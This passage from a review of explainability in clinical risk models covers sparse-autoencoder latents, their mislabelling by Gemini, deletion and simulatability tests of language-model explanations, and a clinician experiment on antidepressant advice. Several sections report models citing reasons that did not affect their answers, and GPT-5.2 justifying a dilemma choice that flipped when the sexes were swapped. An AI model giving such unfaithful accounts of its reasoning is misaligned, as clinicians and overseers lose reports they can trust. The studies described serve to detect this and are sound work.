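The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second penalises using many latents at once, where $z$ stands for their strengths and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In the version that produced the "anxiety" latent, a hard limit largely replaces the penalty, so only 64 of the dictionary's 8,192 latents can be active for any token. Mu and Chen trained this version on 200,000 notes from one Boston hospital.

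Because so few latents are available for each token, training tends to produce latents that capture patterns found across many notes. Some of these patterns are clinical concepts, but the objective rewards only accurate copying, so a common way of writing a drug dose can get a latent as easily as a symptom can.

### How the latents get their names

Mu and Chen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to name the latents. They gave it the ten passages in which each latent was most active, and it wrote a short description, judged whether the concept was related to 30-day mortality, and suggested search terms for ICD-10-CM, the American catalogue of diagnosis codes. Software looked up the terms, and Gemini chose from the resulting codes.

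The lookup stops Gemini from inventing codes, but the codes can still be wrong. The published prompt requires exactly five medical search terms for every latent. If a latent responds to formatting, Gemini must use whatever medical context is visible in the passages, so it could label a latent for semicolons with a diagnosis.

Gemini classified 79% of the latents in this dictionary as related to mortality, which seems high given that the dictionary also has to reproduce headings and punctuation. The prompt described the model as predicting death, which may have biased Gemini toward finding a connection.

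Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times, and all three runs gave the same answer about mortality for 87.5% of latents. This shows that Gemini is fairly consistent, but it could easily repeat the same mistake when given the same ten passages each time. No clinicians checked the labels, which Mu and Chen acknowledge as a limitation.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter procedure in *Position*. Researchers show the labelling model passages in which a latent is strongly active alongside passages in which it is not. A language model then marks the named concept in other texts, and the researchers measure how well these marks agree with the latent's activity. A label that is too broad or too narrow should score poorly.

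### Removing traces of how staff write

Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST) is meant to stop a model from relying on documentation artefacts, which are patterns that predict death only because of how a hospital writes its notes. Examples include line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replaced names and dates when the notes were anonymised.

CAST treats a latent as an artefact only if all three labelling runs call it one and judge it unrelated to mortality. About half of the latents that at least one run had flagged met this standard. The software then subtracts them from the model's internal activity:

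$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the strength of latent $j$ at token $t$, and $d_j$ is the latent's direction. The rest of the activity is unchanged, including any part the autoencoder did not reconstruct. Mu and Chen then trained the model's upper layers to predict death from the cleaned activity.

The subtraction can also remove clinical information. One suppressed latent responds to tick-boxes, such as a "( x ) yes" recording whether staff had considered some service. Although the brackets are formatting, the x records an answer, which in a psychiatric note might be whether the patient had agreed a safety plan. Mu and Chen accept that artefact latents may contain valid information and recommend that experts review them.

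Some formatting also seems to remain in the text. A latent labelled as the presence or absence of major surgery is active on "major surgical or invasive procedure :", which looks like a section heading. On average, the latent lowers the predicted risk.

### What the cleaning did for accuracy

The dataset contained 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 patients, and about 1,830 of the notes were followed by death within 30 days. Mu and Chen excluded patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. The table compares methods that used ClinicalBERT and, where relevant, the dictionary containing the "anxiety" latent. The tuned F1 uses the cut-off that worked best on separate data.

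| Method | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1, fixed cut-off | F1, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.832 | 0.231 | 0.260 | 0.294 |
| Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.855 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.300 |
| Simple classifier using only the latents | 0.827 | 0.218 | 0.263 | 0.254 |
| CAST | 0.858 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.300 |

CAST did better than ordinary training, but deleting the artefacts from the text beforehand did almost as well, except on F1 at the fixed cut-off. Tuning the cut-off removed that difference. Deleting text was less reliable with other versions of the model. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training in eight combinations of model, layer and autoencoder. CAST significantly improved the AUC in four, but it didn't significantly improve the area under the precision-recall curve or the tuned F1 in any. They used a single random seed, so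 the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

GPT-4, now an old model, scored an F1 of 0.324 without training on the task. Mu and Chen's case for CAST therefore depends more on being able to inspect the model than on its accuracy.

In the version above, CAST's predicted probabilities also differed from observed death rates by about 21 percentage points on average, although only 3.6% of the test notes were followed by death. A clinician could use the output to rank patients, but it is not a reliable estimate of a patient's chance of dying. Mu and Chen describe CAST as a research tool that is not ready for clinical use.

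### How much each latent contributes

To explain a prediction, CAST gives each latent an attribution. Let $s$ be the model's log-odds of death for one note. The attribution of latent $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\langle \nabla_t s,\, d_j \rangle.$$

The term in angle brackets is a slope that measures how fast the log-odds rise as the activity at token $t$ moves in the latent's direction. CAST multiplies this slope by the latent's strength at that token and adds up the products over the note. If the "anxiety" latent is active at two tokens, with strength 2.0 and slope 0.04 at the first and strength 1.5 and slope 0.02 at the second, its attribution is (2.0 × 0.04) + (1.5 × 0.02) = 0.11.

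The slope is exact only for tiny changes, so the result is an approximation. The exact method would remove one latent, rerun the upper layers and record the change in log-odds, but the whole dictionary would take 8,192 runs per note. Mu and Chen used the exact method on about 180 latents in each of 30 notes. The average rank correlation between the approximate and exact effects was 0.976, so the formula ranked these latents in nearly the same order as the exact method.

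It was less accurate at estimating the size of the effects. The average error was 38% of the average effect, so an attribution of +0.13 is approximate. The test didn't cover the model's most confident predictions, because all 30 notes had predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. Within those limits, this is good evidence of faithfulness, and few of the psychiatric systems described above have had a comparable test.

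### Anxiety and a soft abdomen

Mu and Chen averaged each latent's attributions over the test notes in which it was active. The latent labelled "anxiety" averaged +0.13. The largest average increase they list, +0.21, came from a latent labelled as a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds. A contribution of +0.13 would raise a predicted probability of 10% to about 11%, and +0.21 would raise it to about 12%.

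A soft abdomen is a normal finding. The sample passage reads "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal", where "nt" and "nd" mean not tender and not distended. Both latents appear only in the paper's appendix. The main text lists palliative care (+0.18), metastatic cancer (+0.04) and acute kidney failure (+0.02) as factors that raise the risk. This selection makes the model look more medically sensible than the full list does.

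A clinician who saw "soft abdomen" raising the risk of death would probably distrust the model. But Gemini chose the code R19.1 for this latent, which stands for abnormal bowel sounds. If the screen displayed that official name instead, the clinician might look for an abdominal problem the patient doesn't have.

"Anxiety" would raise no such suspicion. The clinician might conclude that anxious patients are more likely to die, or even that treating this patient's anxiety would lower the risk. The published data don't support either conclusion, because several explanations fit both latents:

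| Possible explanation | "Anxiety" | "Soft abdomen" |
|---|---|---|
| Real association | Breathless or dying patients may be anxious more often | Doctors may examine the abdomen more often in sicker patients |
| Trace of how staff write | Sicker patients may have longer drug lists that give a reason for each drug | Some wards may use this shorthand more, and have sicker patients |
| Wrong label | The latent may respond to antidepressants, or to any dose followed by a reason | The latent may respond to any string of examination shorthand |

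The only published passage for the "anxiety" latent is "20mg daily for depression / anxiety". It contains a dose, a reason for prescribing and two diagnoses, so it fits every explanation in the middle column.

Another possible explanation is the way the attribution is calculated. It compares a note with the same note minus the latent, whereas SHAP can compare a patient with typical patients. If nearly every discharge note describes a soft abdomen, the latent may add about 0.21 to nearly everyone's log-odds, and the model can offset this with a lower starting value. The latent would then have a large attribution but do little to separate patients who die from those who survive. Publishing the number of notes in which each latent is active, and its average contribution in each group, would help settle this.

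Developers could easily test the other explanations by changing "anxiety" to "high blood pressure" in the sample passage. If the latent stayed just as active, it would be responding mainly to the way the prescription is written. Clinicians could also read passages at every level of the latent's activity, including some where it is inactive. To find out whether anxiety itself is associated with death, researchers would have to label anxiety directly in the notes and compare patients with similar ages and illnesses.

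These tests would matter more in psychiatry, where wrong labels would less often look absurd. "Soft abdomen" stands out because it makes no medical sense as a sign of danger. In psychiatric notes, even standard phrases are full of symptom names. A latent that activates on the template line "denies suicidal ideation" could easily be labeled "suicidal ideation", and few psychiatrists would question that label as a reason for a high score.

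### A faithful number under the wrong name

The attribution formula uses the latent's strength, its direction and the slope of the prediction, but not the latent's label. Renaming the "anxiety" latent "blood pressure" would leave its attribution at +0.13 and the rank correlation at 0.976. The correlation is therefore evidence that this latent raised the predicted risk, but not that it represents anxiety.

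Two other labels in the study illustrate the problem. The main text labels one latent, at +0.15, as an exacerbation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The appendix describes the same latent as worsening or new symptoms, and its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like advice to patients about when to call a doctor. The latent's other code is for an exacerbation of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, so the search may have matched only the word "exacerbation".

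Another latent, labelled clinical improvement, raises the predicted risk by 0.09. In its sample passage, an "area on buttocks has improved since admission". This sounds like a pressure sore, which is common in patients who cannot get out of bed. If so, the label describes the improvement but not the poor health that the sore suggests.

Asking clinicians whether the labels look sensible would not reliably catch such mistakes. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to label latents, in models that predict death, readmission and long stays from intensive-care measurements. Four clinicians rated the dictionaries as clinically plausible, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40. The lung-disease label above would probably also score well on such a scale.

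Even a correctly labelled latent would not let a clinician reliably correct a prediction, because the other latents and the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct may also carry information about anxiety to the prediction.

### Features that miss their own concept

Labels come from passages that activate a latent, so they don't show how often it stays inactive when it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this using general English text. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

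Most latents did well, but among 1,347 that an automatic test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. People judged 79% of 62 new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it, so flaws in the new passages don't explain the failures.

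One known cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one. Training encourages sparse activations, so a latent for mathematics may stay inactive when one for algebra is active. Similarly, an "anxiety" latent might stay inactive for panic attacks because another latent covers them. A clinician who saw no anxiety bar could then wrongly assume that the notes of a patient with daily panic attacks contained no sign of anxiety.

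Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. CAST's dictionary is much smaller, so its latents may be more sensitive, but nobody has measured this on clinical notes. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare latents and latents that need a long passage to activate, which might include many psychiatric ones.

### A different dictionary after every training run

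An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different latents from the same data. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders three times on a model of coded health records and looked for latents with closely matching directions in all three runs. In the middle layer they studied in most detail, only 21% of latents matched, compared with the 30% they cite for language models.

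A hospital that retrained its software could therefore find that the "anxiety" bar had vanished, or had split into one bar for anxious mood and another for sedatives, even though the patients and their records were the same. Neither dictionary is necessarily wrong, since there may be several reasonable ways to divide up the same activity. But a clinician who had learned what the old bar meant would have to learn what the new ones mean.

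Mu and Chen have some evidence of stability. They trained three types of autoencoder, and latents for walking independently were among the strongest signs of lower risk in all three. The "anxiety" and "soft abdomen" latents appear on the published lists for only one type.

### Latents in coded health records

The model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied processes sequences of codes for laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses instead of text. In its first layer, nearly half of the latents each responded to only one code. By the middle layer, the average latent responded to about 30 different codes, usually from one broad category such as laboratory tests.

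One latent responded most strongly to benzodiazepines, and also to opioids and the anaesthetic propofol. Doctors prescribe benzodiazepines for anxiety, so someone who saw only the top code might label this latent "anxiety treatment". Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the combination as sedation of patients on ventilators, which is much more likely in intensive care.

They also tested how well simple classifiers could predict death from the latents, from the model's original activity, and from plain counts of the codes:

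| AUC for predicting death | Latents | Original activity | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 208 hospitals, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Intensive care, one hospital, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Outpatients, one year of records, three-year outcome | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The latents did worse than the original activity in all three tests and worse than simple counting in two, although the outpatient test included only 41 deaths. When the classifiers had the whole record, the latents did better than the original activity, with AUCs above 0.99 in intensive care. But those records included events near the end of the stay, such as orders for comfort care, that make the outcome nearly obvious.

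Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether latents affect a model's output as their names suggest. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called the INR. If latents for a high INR encode this relationship, removing them should weaken warfarin's effect in the patient histories the model generates. In three of four experiments, removing them changed the effect more than removing random latents did on average, but one of those changes was in the wrong direction. All four results were within the range produced by removing random latents.

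### The nearest psychiatric studies

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to use a sparse autoencoder to explain predictions of psychiatric readmission, suicide attempts, the onset of psychosis or response to treatment. Two studies come fairly close. One of them, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), applies sparse autoencoders to models that detect suicidal ideation in text. These models classify what someone has written rather than predict a later event. *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that a latent may still reflect a mixture of signals.

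*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) describes an autoencoder that predicts people's scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire from a language model's internal activity after the model has processed their answers to open-ended questions. The autoencoder is trained both to reconstruct this activity and to predict the scores. This should make its latents more relevant to depression, but it also favors latents that encode any information that helps the prediction, much as joint training does in a concept bottleneck.

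A psychiatric study could use the same checks as Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who in *Glyph* used sparse autoencoders to look for early signs of disease in patients who had abdominal CT scans. They kept 397 of 4,285 latents because each predicted at least one later diagnosis, then tested the associations on other patients. At a second site, 74% of them replicated. They also adjusted for measured confounders, which weakened associations that only reflected general illness. The "anxiety" latent needs the same adjustment, since very ill patients may well be more anxious.

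Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 tasks in which classifiers using an autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on a language model's activity. Anxiety and insomnia are known concepts, so a hospital that wants to score them would do better to train a model on labelled examples. An autoencoder could be more useful to the developers of a readmission model, who may not suspect that their model relies on a form that staff fill in only for patients they are already worried about. If the developers found a latent that responds to this form, they could search the notes for the form itself and test its effect without relying on the latent or its label.

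## Symptoms that a language model cites but does not use

A large language model can estimate a patient's risk and list its reasons in the same reply. The reasons are already in clinical words, so nobody has to label hidden features afterwards, as someone must with the "anxiety" latent. But the model generates these reasons like any other text, one likely word at a time. "Insomnia" is a likely word in an explanation of suicide risk whether or not this patient's insomnia affected the estimate.

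### Reasons for a suicide-risk estimate

McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, tested such a model on discharge notes from general medical and surgical wards at two academic medical centres in Massachusetts. No patients came from locked psychiatric units or psychiatric hospitals. Among 458,053 adults, they identified 1,995 who later died by suicide or accident, and matched each with five others of similar age, sex and physical health. They included accidents because death certificates record some suicides as accidents.

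The model was a small version of Llama that its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The prompt included an instruction to act as a skilled psychiatrist and a summary of known risk and protective factors. The model had to rate the risk of suicide in the next 12 months from 0 to 1 and list relevant factors.

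The model's c-statistic was 0.64. This measure extends the AUC to outcomes that can occur at any time during follow-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 0.67 on the same patients. A Llama model of the same size that wrote no chain of thought also reached 0.64, so writing one did not improve the model's ranking of patients. McCoy and Perlis consider neither their model nor GPT-4o accurate enough for clinical use.

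Researchers used software to sort the words in the model's chain of thought into 25 topics, then tested whether patients whose text contained more of a topic were more likely to have a recorded death. More text about substance abuse was associated with more deaths. More text about lethal means was associated with fewer, perhaps because the model was noting that a patient had no access to them, since the topics don't distinguish between having access and lacking it.

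Among the 1,995 patients with the highest estimates, text about surgery and age-related illness was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratios of 0.79 and 0.77), so these topics seem to mark false alarms, although the abstract links them to correct predictions. Among the patients with the lowest estimates, text about falls was associated with more deaths, so it marks deaths the model missed. One possible reason is that the prompt covered only suicide, while the outcome included accidents.

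A symptom that a model cites can correlate with the outcome without having influenced the model's estimate. Suppose a model raises its estimate of a patient's risk of death whenever a note mentions detox, and then cites depression in its chain of thought. If patients in detox die more often, mentions of depression in the chain of thought will also correlate with death, even if deleting depression from the notes would leave every estimate unchanged. To find out what influenced an estimate, researchers have to change the note and run the model again.

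### Deleting a symptom and asking again

An invented discharge note describes a man with an earlier suicide attempt, hopelessness, heavy drinking and insomnia. A model scores his risk at 64 out of 100, calls anything from 50 upwards "high", and cites all four concepts. A researcher deletes them from the note and reruns the model:

| Deleted from the note | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | High |
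| Earlier attempt | 38 | Not high |
| Hopelessness | 54 | High |
| Heavy drinking | 55 | High |
| Insomnia | 64 | High |
| Hopelessness and heavy drinking | 44 | Not high |

The scores show that the earlier attempt, hopelessness and drinking all affected the prediction, while insomnia had no effect on the score. When the researcher deleted each concept on its own, the answer changed only for the earlier attempt. With hopelessness deleted, the other evidence was still enough for "high", so the answer stayed the same even though the model had used the concept.

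Deleting insomnia from a note may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model uses insomnia, because the model can infer it from a nightly sleeping tablet still listed in the note. A deletion can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the symptom, such as leaving a garbled sentence. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. A careful researcher would remove every trace of the symptom, run each version several times, and compare the results with those from deleting an irrelevant detail of similar length.

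Deleting "sleeps badly" from the text tests what the model does when nobody has recorded how the patient sleeps. Replacing it with "sleeps well" avoids leaving a gap, but tests what the model does when the patient has no insomnia.

### Six models and 150 exam questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a deletion test on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. Six language models answered and named the clinical concepts behind their choice, usually five. The researchers then deleted each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. They call the result the Causal Faithfulness Score:

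$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The model in the invented example would score 1/4, or 0.25.

Across all 900 combinations of model and question, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. Symptoms passed least often, at 19.2% (about 30 of 156). The rate was 21.2% for disease processes, 26.1% for diagnostic findings, 31.1% for treatments and 31.8% for anatomy.

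With a sample of 156, the true share of cited symptoms that pass this test could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14% to 26%, a range that includes the average for all concepts. The study therefore supports the claim that most cited symptoms fail the test much more strongly than the claim that symptoms fail it more often than other concepts do. The categories are also rough. A set of rules assigned them, and in the published example those rules classify a newborn's malformed features as a symptom.

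The study names internal medicine, surgery, pharmacology and paediatrics among its specialties but does not report how many questions, if any, were psychiatric. The models also chose answers to exam questions rather than predicting outcomes for real patients. Deleting a symptom from a psychiatric note might change the answer more often than it did in the study, because symptoms define most psychiatric diagnoses, or less often, because notes often record the same symptom in several places.

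Chance may account for some of the concepts that passed. In another experiment, the team had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times while keeping every clinical detail. Comparing the two experiments is revealing:

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
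| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, deleting a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than harmless rewording did. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question, while deletion removes only a few words. Still, it suggests that some concepts were counted as "used" only because an unstable answer happened to change when they were deleted.

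The published example adds to this doubt. GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism for a newborn with a heart defect, and the test counted both as driving its answer. Neither term appears in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. One of the three rewordings also changed the model's answer to this question. The test probably also missed some concepts that the models did use, since the team acknowledges that redundant clues may have remained after a deletion. The true share of concepts that the models used could be higher or lower than 23.3%.

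### Why the usual checks did not reveal it

Suppose the model in the invented example relied entirely on the earlier attempt and added insomnia because explanations of suicide risk usually mention it. It could still be right about this patient, give the same answer in ten runs out of ten, and agree with five other models. Accuracy, agreement between runs and agreement between models can't show whether insomnia had any influence, because they are measured only from the answers, which would be the same either way.

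The team claims that correct and consistent answers tend to have less faithful reasons. The average faithfulness score (CFS) was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Models that gave the same answer more often across ten runs also scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.466. The team suggests that the models had learned reliable shortcuts and then supplied plausible reasons.

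A simpler explanation is that a model's stable answers, which are more often correct, would get lower scores even if every explanation it gave were faithful. If a case contains four clear signs of delirium, a model may use all four and answer "delirium" every time, even when any one of them is deleted. In a borderline case, its answer varies between runs, and almost any deletion can change it. The results by difficulty fit this, with MiniMax-M2.5 scoring 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones.

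Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap may not mean that the models had different reasons, because repeated runs of the same model also shared only about 3% to 13% of their concepts, even though an automatic measure rated the accompanying reasoning as fairly similar in meaning. The comparison probably counts "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts, in which case much of the apparent disagreement between models is a matter of wording.

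### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar cases. If a model attributes a patient's high risk to an earlier suicide attempt, an observer should expect the model to predict a lower risk for a similar patient with no earlier attempt.

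In their experiment, a model answered a question about one person and explained its answer. Other language models, acting as observers, then predicted its answer about a second person who differed in at most two details. They did this with and without the explanation. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

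If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Much of this help did not depend on the explanation coming from the model itself. Replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer reduced the gain only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Language models may judge people by similar, fairly conventional criteria, so any sensible account of those criteria helps predict their answers. The remaining difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, is better evidence that a model's explanation contains information specific to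 that model.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

None of the seven datasets was psychiatric. Three were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence, and the models read short descriptions built from data fields, which are much tidier than clinical notes. The average gain ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, and some models' explanations did not help on some datasets. The observers were language models, so it is unknown whether clinicians would predict better after reading the explanations.

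These findings are compatible with the deletion test. An explanation that cites an earlier attempt and insomnia can help an observer predict the model's answers even if only the attempt affects them. Mayne and colleagues score the explanation as a whole. A clinician who doubts that her patient still has insomnia needs to know whether that symptom affected the estimate, and to find out, someone has to change it in the input and rerun the model.

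### A quotation and a score for each reason

A language model can also explain another model's prediction, as in CHiRPE's narratives. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which adds a quotation and an attribution to each reason. One of its tasks is to predict from a child's records up to age three whether the child will later be diagnosed with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The dataset contained 1,767 children who were later diagnosed and 7,989 who were not.

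EviGen cuts the notes into passages of 200 tokens. A trained network selects passages and diagnostic codes that help predict the diagnosis, and calculates a probability. Integrated gradients then gives each selected item an attribution score, using slopes much like those in the attribution to latents. A language model writes the explanation only after these steps. For each factor, it provides a summary, a word-for-word quotation, brief reasoning and the attribution score.

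In the published example, the model predicts ADHD with a probability of 0.84. The highest-scoring factors are ADHD in the child's brother, father and sister (+0.36) and birth at 32 weeks (+0.28). The scores are contributions to the model's output, so +0.36 does not mean 36 percentage points. The model's AUC for ADHD was 0.704, compared with 0.615 for the best language model without training on the task. The team excluded children who already had an ADHD code, but did not thoroughly check the early notes for mentions of suspected ADHD.

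A clinician needs to know both that a quoted passage is in the record and that it moved the prediction. EviGen checks these separately.

Software checks the record by comparing each quotation with the cited note and flagging mismatches. All five quotations matched in 83% of the ADHD explanations written by Llama-3.1-70B and in 60% of those written by Qwen3-32B. But a matching quotation can still mislead, since "family history of ADHD" exactly matches part of "no family history of ADHD". Displaying the whole sentence would be an easy safeguard.

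Li and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if the record supports it and it passes a GPT-4o check that the reasoning follows from the quotation. At best, 69% of ADHD explanations passed every check, using a competing method; EviGen's best was 65%. An explanation could pass every check while citing five true facts that had no effect on the prediction.

The attributions address that problem. To test them, the team let the prediction network use only the five passages with the highest scores. On another task, predicting death within a year of leaving hospital, the AUC was 0.868, close to the full system's 0.871. Five passages chosen by a standard text search gave 0.661. This is good evidence that the scores identify passages the network can use to make predictions. However, the published test covers only mortality, and it keeps the top passages instead of deleting them, so it doesn't measure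 how much the prediction depends on any one of them.

The score is also for the whole passage, while the explanation quotes only a sentence or two. If the passage about the family's ADHD also mentioned a speech delay, part of the +0.36 could come from the delay. The clinician could then wrongly attribute the whole score to the family's ADHD, even though the quotation and the score are both accurate.

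The language model has to justify whatever passages it receives. The prompt for the mortality task requires its reasoning to match the direction of the score and to present template text as a sign of the patient's engagement with healthcare. If a standard form drove the prediction, the explanation would make the form sound clinically meaningful. A plain label such as "template text" would be more useful to a clinician deciding whether to trust the estimate.

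Seven medical students compared explanations for 20 patients, and six preferred EviGen's. The students could not see the records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so the pilot could not test whether the quotations and scores would help them find mistakes.

### Checking the text against the model

Software can also check statements about the prediction before a clinician reads them. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* tested this with a model that predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The researcher hid the results of up to four costly tests in 307 people's data, had language models write explanations from the attributions, then restored the results to see what changed. The study is only indirect evidence about other psychiatric outcomes, but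 its method would apply to them too.

Between 12% and 23% of one prediction model's total attribution went to tests whose results were missing, because the software had filled the gaps with substitutes such as average values. The same could happen in a psychiatric model if a patient never completed a sleep questionnaire. The explanation might then cite the patient's sleep as evidence, even though the model had only an average from other people.

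The language models also stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction. Even when the prompt named the missing tests, only 27% to 41% of these statements were correct. Checking the statements against the prediction model raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. The checks did not improve statements about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, partly because the rule-based checker missed most such errors. If a psychiatric explanation attributes a high score to insomnia, the software could rerun the prediction without insomnia and show the new score beside the sentence.

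## Choosing an antidepressant with machine advice: an experiment with 220 clinicians

Software can check whether an explanation matches the model, but testing whether it improves decisions takes an experiment with clinicians. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports one on antidepressant choice. The 220 participants, 195 of them in psychiatry, prescribed for hypothetical patients with depression, sometimes alone and sometimes with advice that seemed to come from a machine-learning model.

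### Seventeen decisions each

Each clinician saw 17 scenarios in random order. Five had no advice. In the other twelve, the screen showed a recommended drug and four alternatives, with two predictions for each. One was the chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months, and the other was the risk that the patient would stop taking it. Jacobs and colleagues simulated these numbers, rather than using a model's output, so that they could control when the advice was wrong. The advice was right in eight scenarios and wrong in four.

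The team based the patients on five descriptions, which it reused with new names and ages. Each description included how long the depression had lasted, an earlier antidepressant that had not worked, one condition that made certain drugs less suitable and one that was irrelevant. For example, one patient had hypertensive heart disease, and the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which is less preferred for such patients under published guidelines.

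Five academic psychopharmacologists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0), and the most common rating became the drug's score for that patient. Clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. Correct recommendations always scored 1 and incorrect ones 0, so a clinician who followed every recommendation would have averaged 0.667.

The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation:

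- none at all
- an empty one, stating only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes
- features: four aspects of the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation
- rules: prescribing advice that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

The features come close to a concept-based explanation, because they name things about the patient that a clinician recognises and can check. But Jacobs and colleagues describe them as highlighting what mattered, and do not say how much each of the four items contributed to the prediction. The rules also link a concept to a choice of drug, but two psychopharmacologists compiled them, so they explain why an expert might choose a drug, not how a model chose one. No real model produced the advice, so none of the explanations could be faithful or unfaithful to one.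 The experiment tested how clinicians respond to plausible clinical reasons when the advice is good and when it is bad.

### What happened to the scores

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, far below the 0.667 they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The last column of the table weights the scores by the experiment's mix of two correct recommendations for every incorrect one.

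| Explanation shown with the advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 | 0.356 |

Wrong advice lowered the average significantly, from 0.357 to 0.299. Right advice raised it to 0.384, but that difference could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation made a significant difference when the advice was right.

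The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong advice with features. Features were the only kind of explanation for which Jacobs and colleagues report a significant drop compared with having no advice. But wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, so more than half of the drop from 0.357 appeared without any features. Only the remaining 0.036 could be due to the features. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals suggest that the true effect of adding features to wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03.

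Jacobs and colleagues' comparison with unaided decisions shows that naming four relevant facts about a patient did not stop bad advice from making clinicians' decisions worse. The comparison is too indirect to establish the stronger claim in their discussion, that explanations can worsen over-reliance.

The rules had the best score with wrong advice, 0.327. Their lead over the features may also be chance, but it could plausibly come from the contraindications they included, since a clinician might notice that one of these conflicted with the recommended drug. If she instead saw "hypertensive heart disease" in a list of features behind a recommendation for venlafaxine, she might assume that the model had allowed for the patient's heart, when the heart disease was the reason to avoid the drug. Jacobs and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing earlier research in which people judged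 simple explanations more probable.

These comparisons are imprecise partly because each clinician saw each kind of explanation with wrong advice only once. If the true effect of the features were 0.036, an experiment would need about seven times as many answers to have a good chance of detecting it.

### Relying on advice too much and too little

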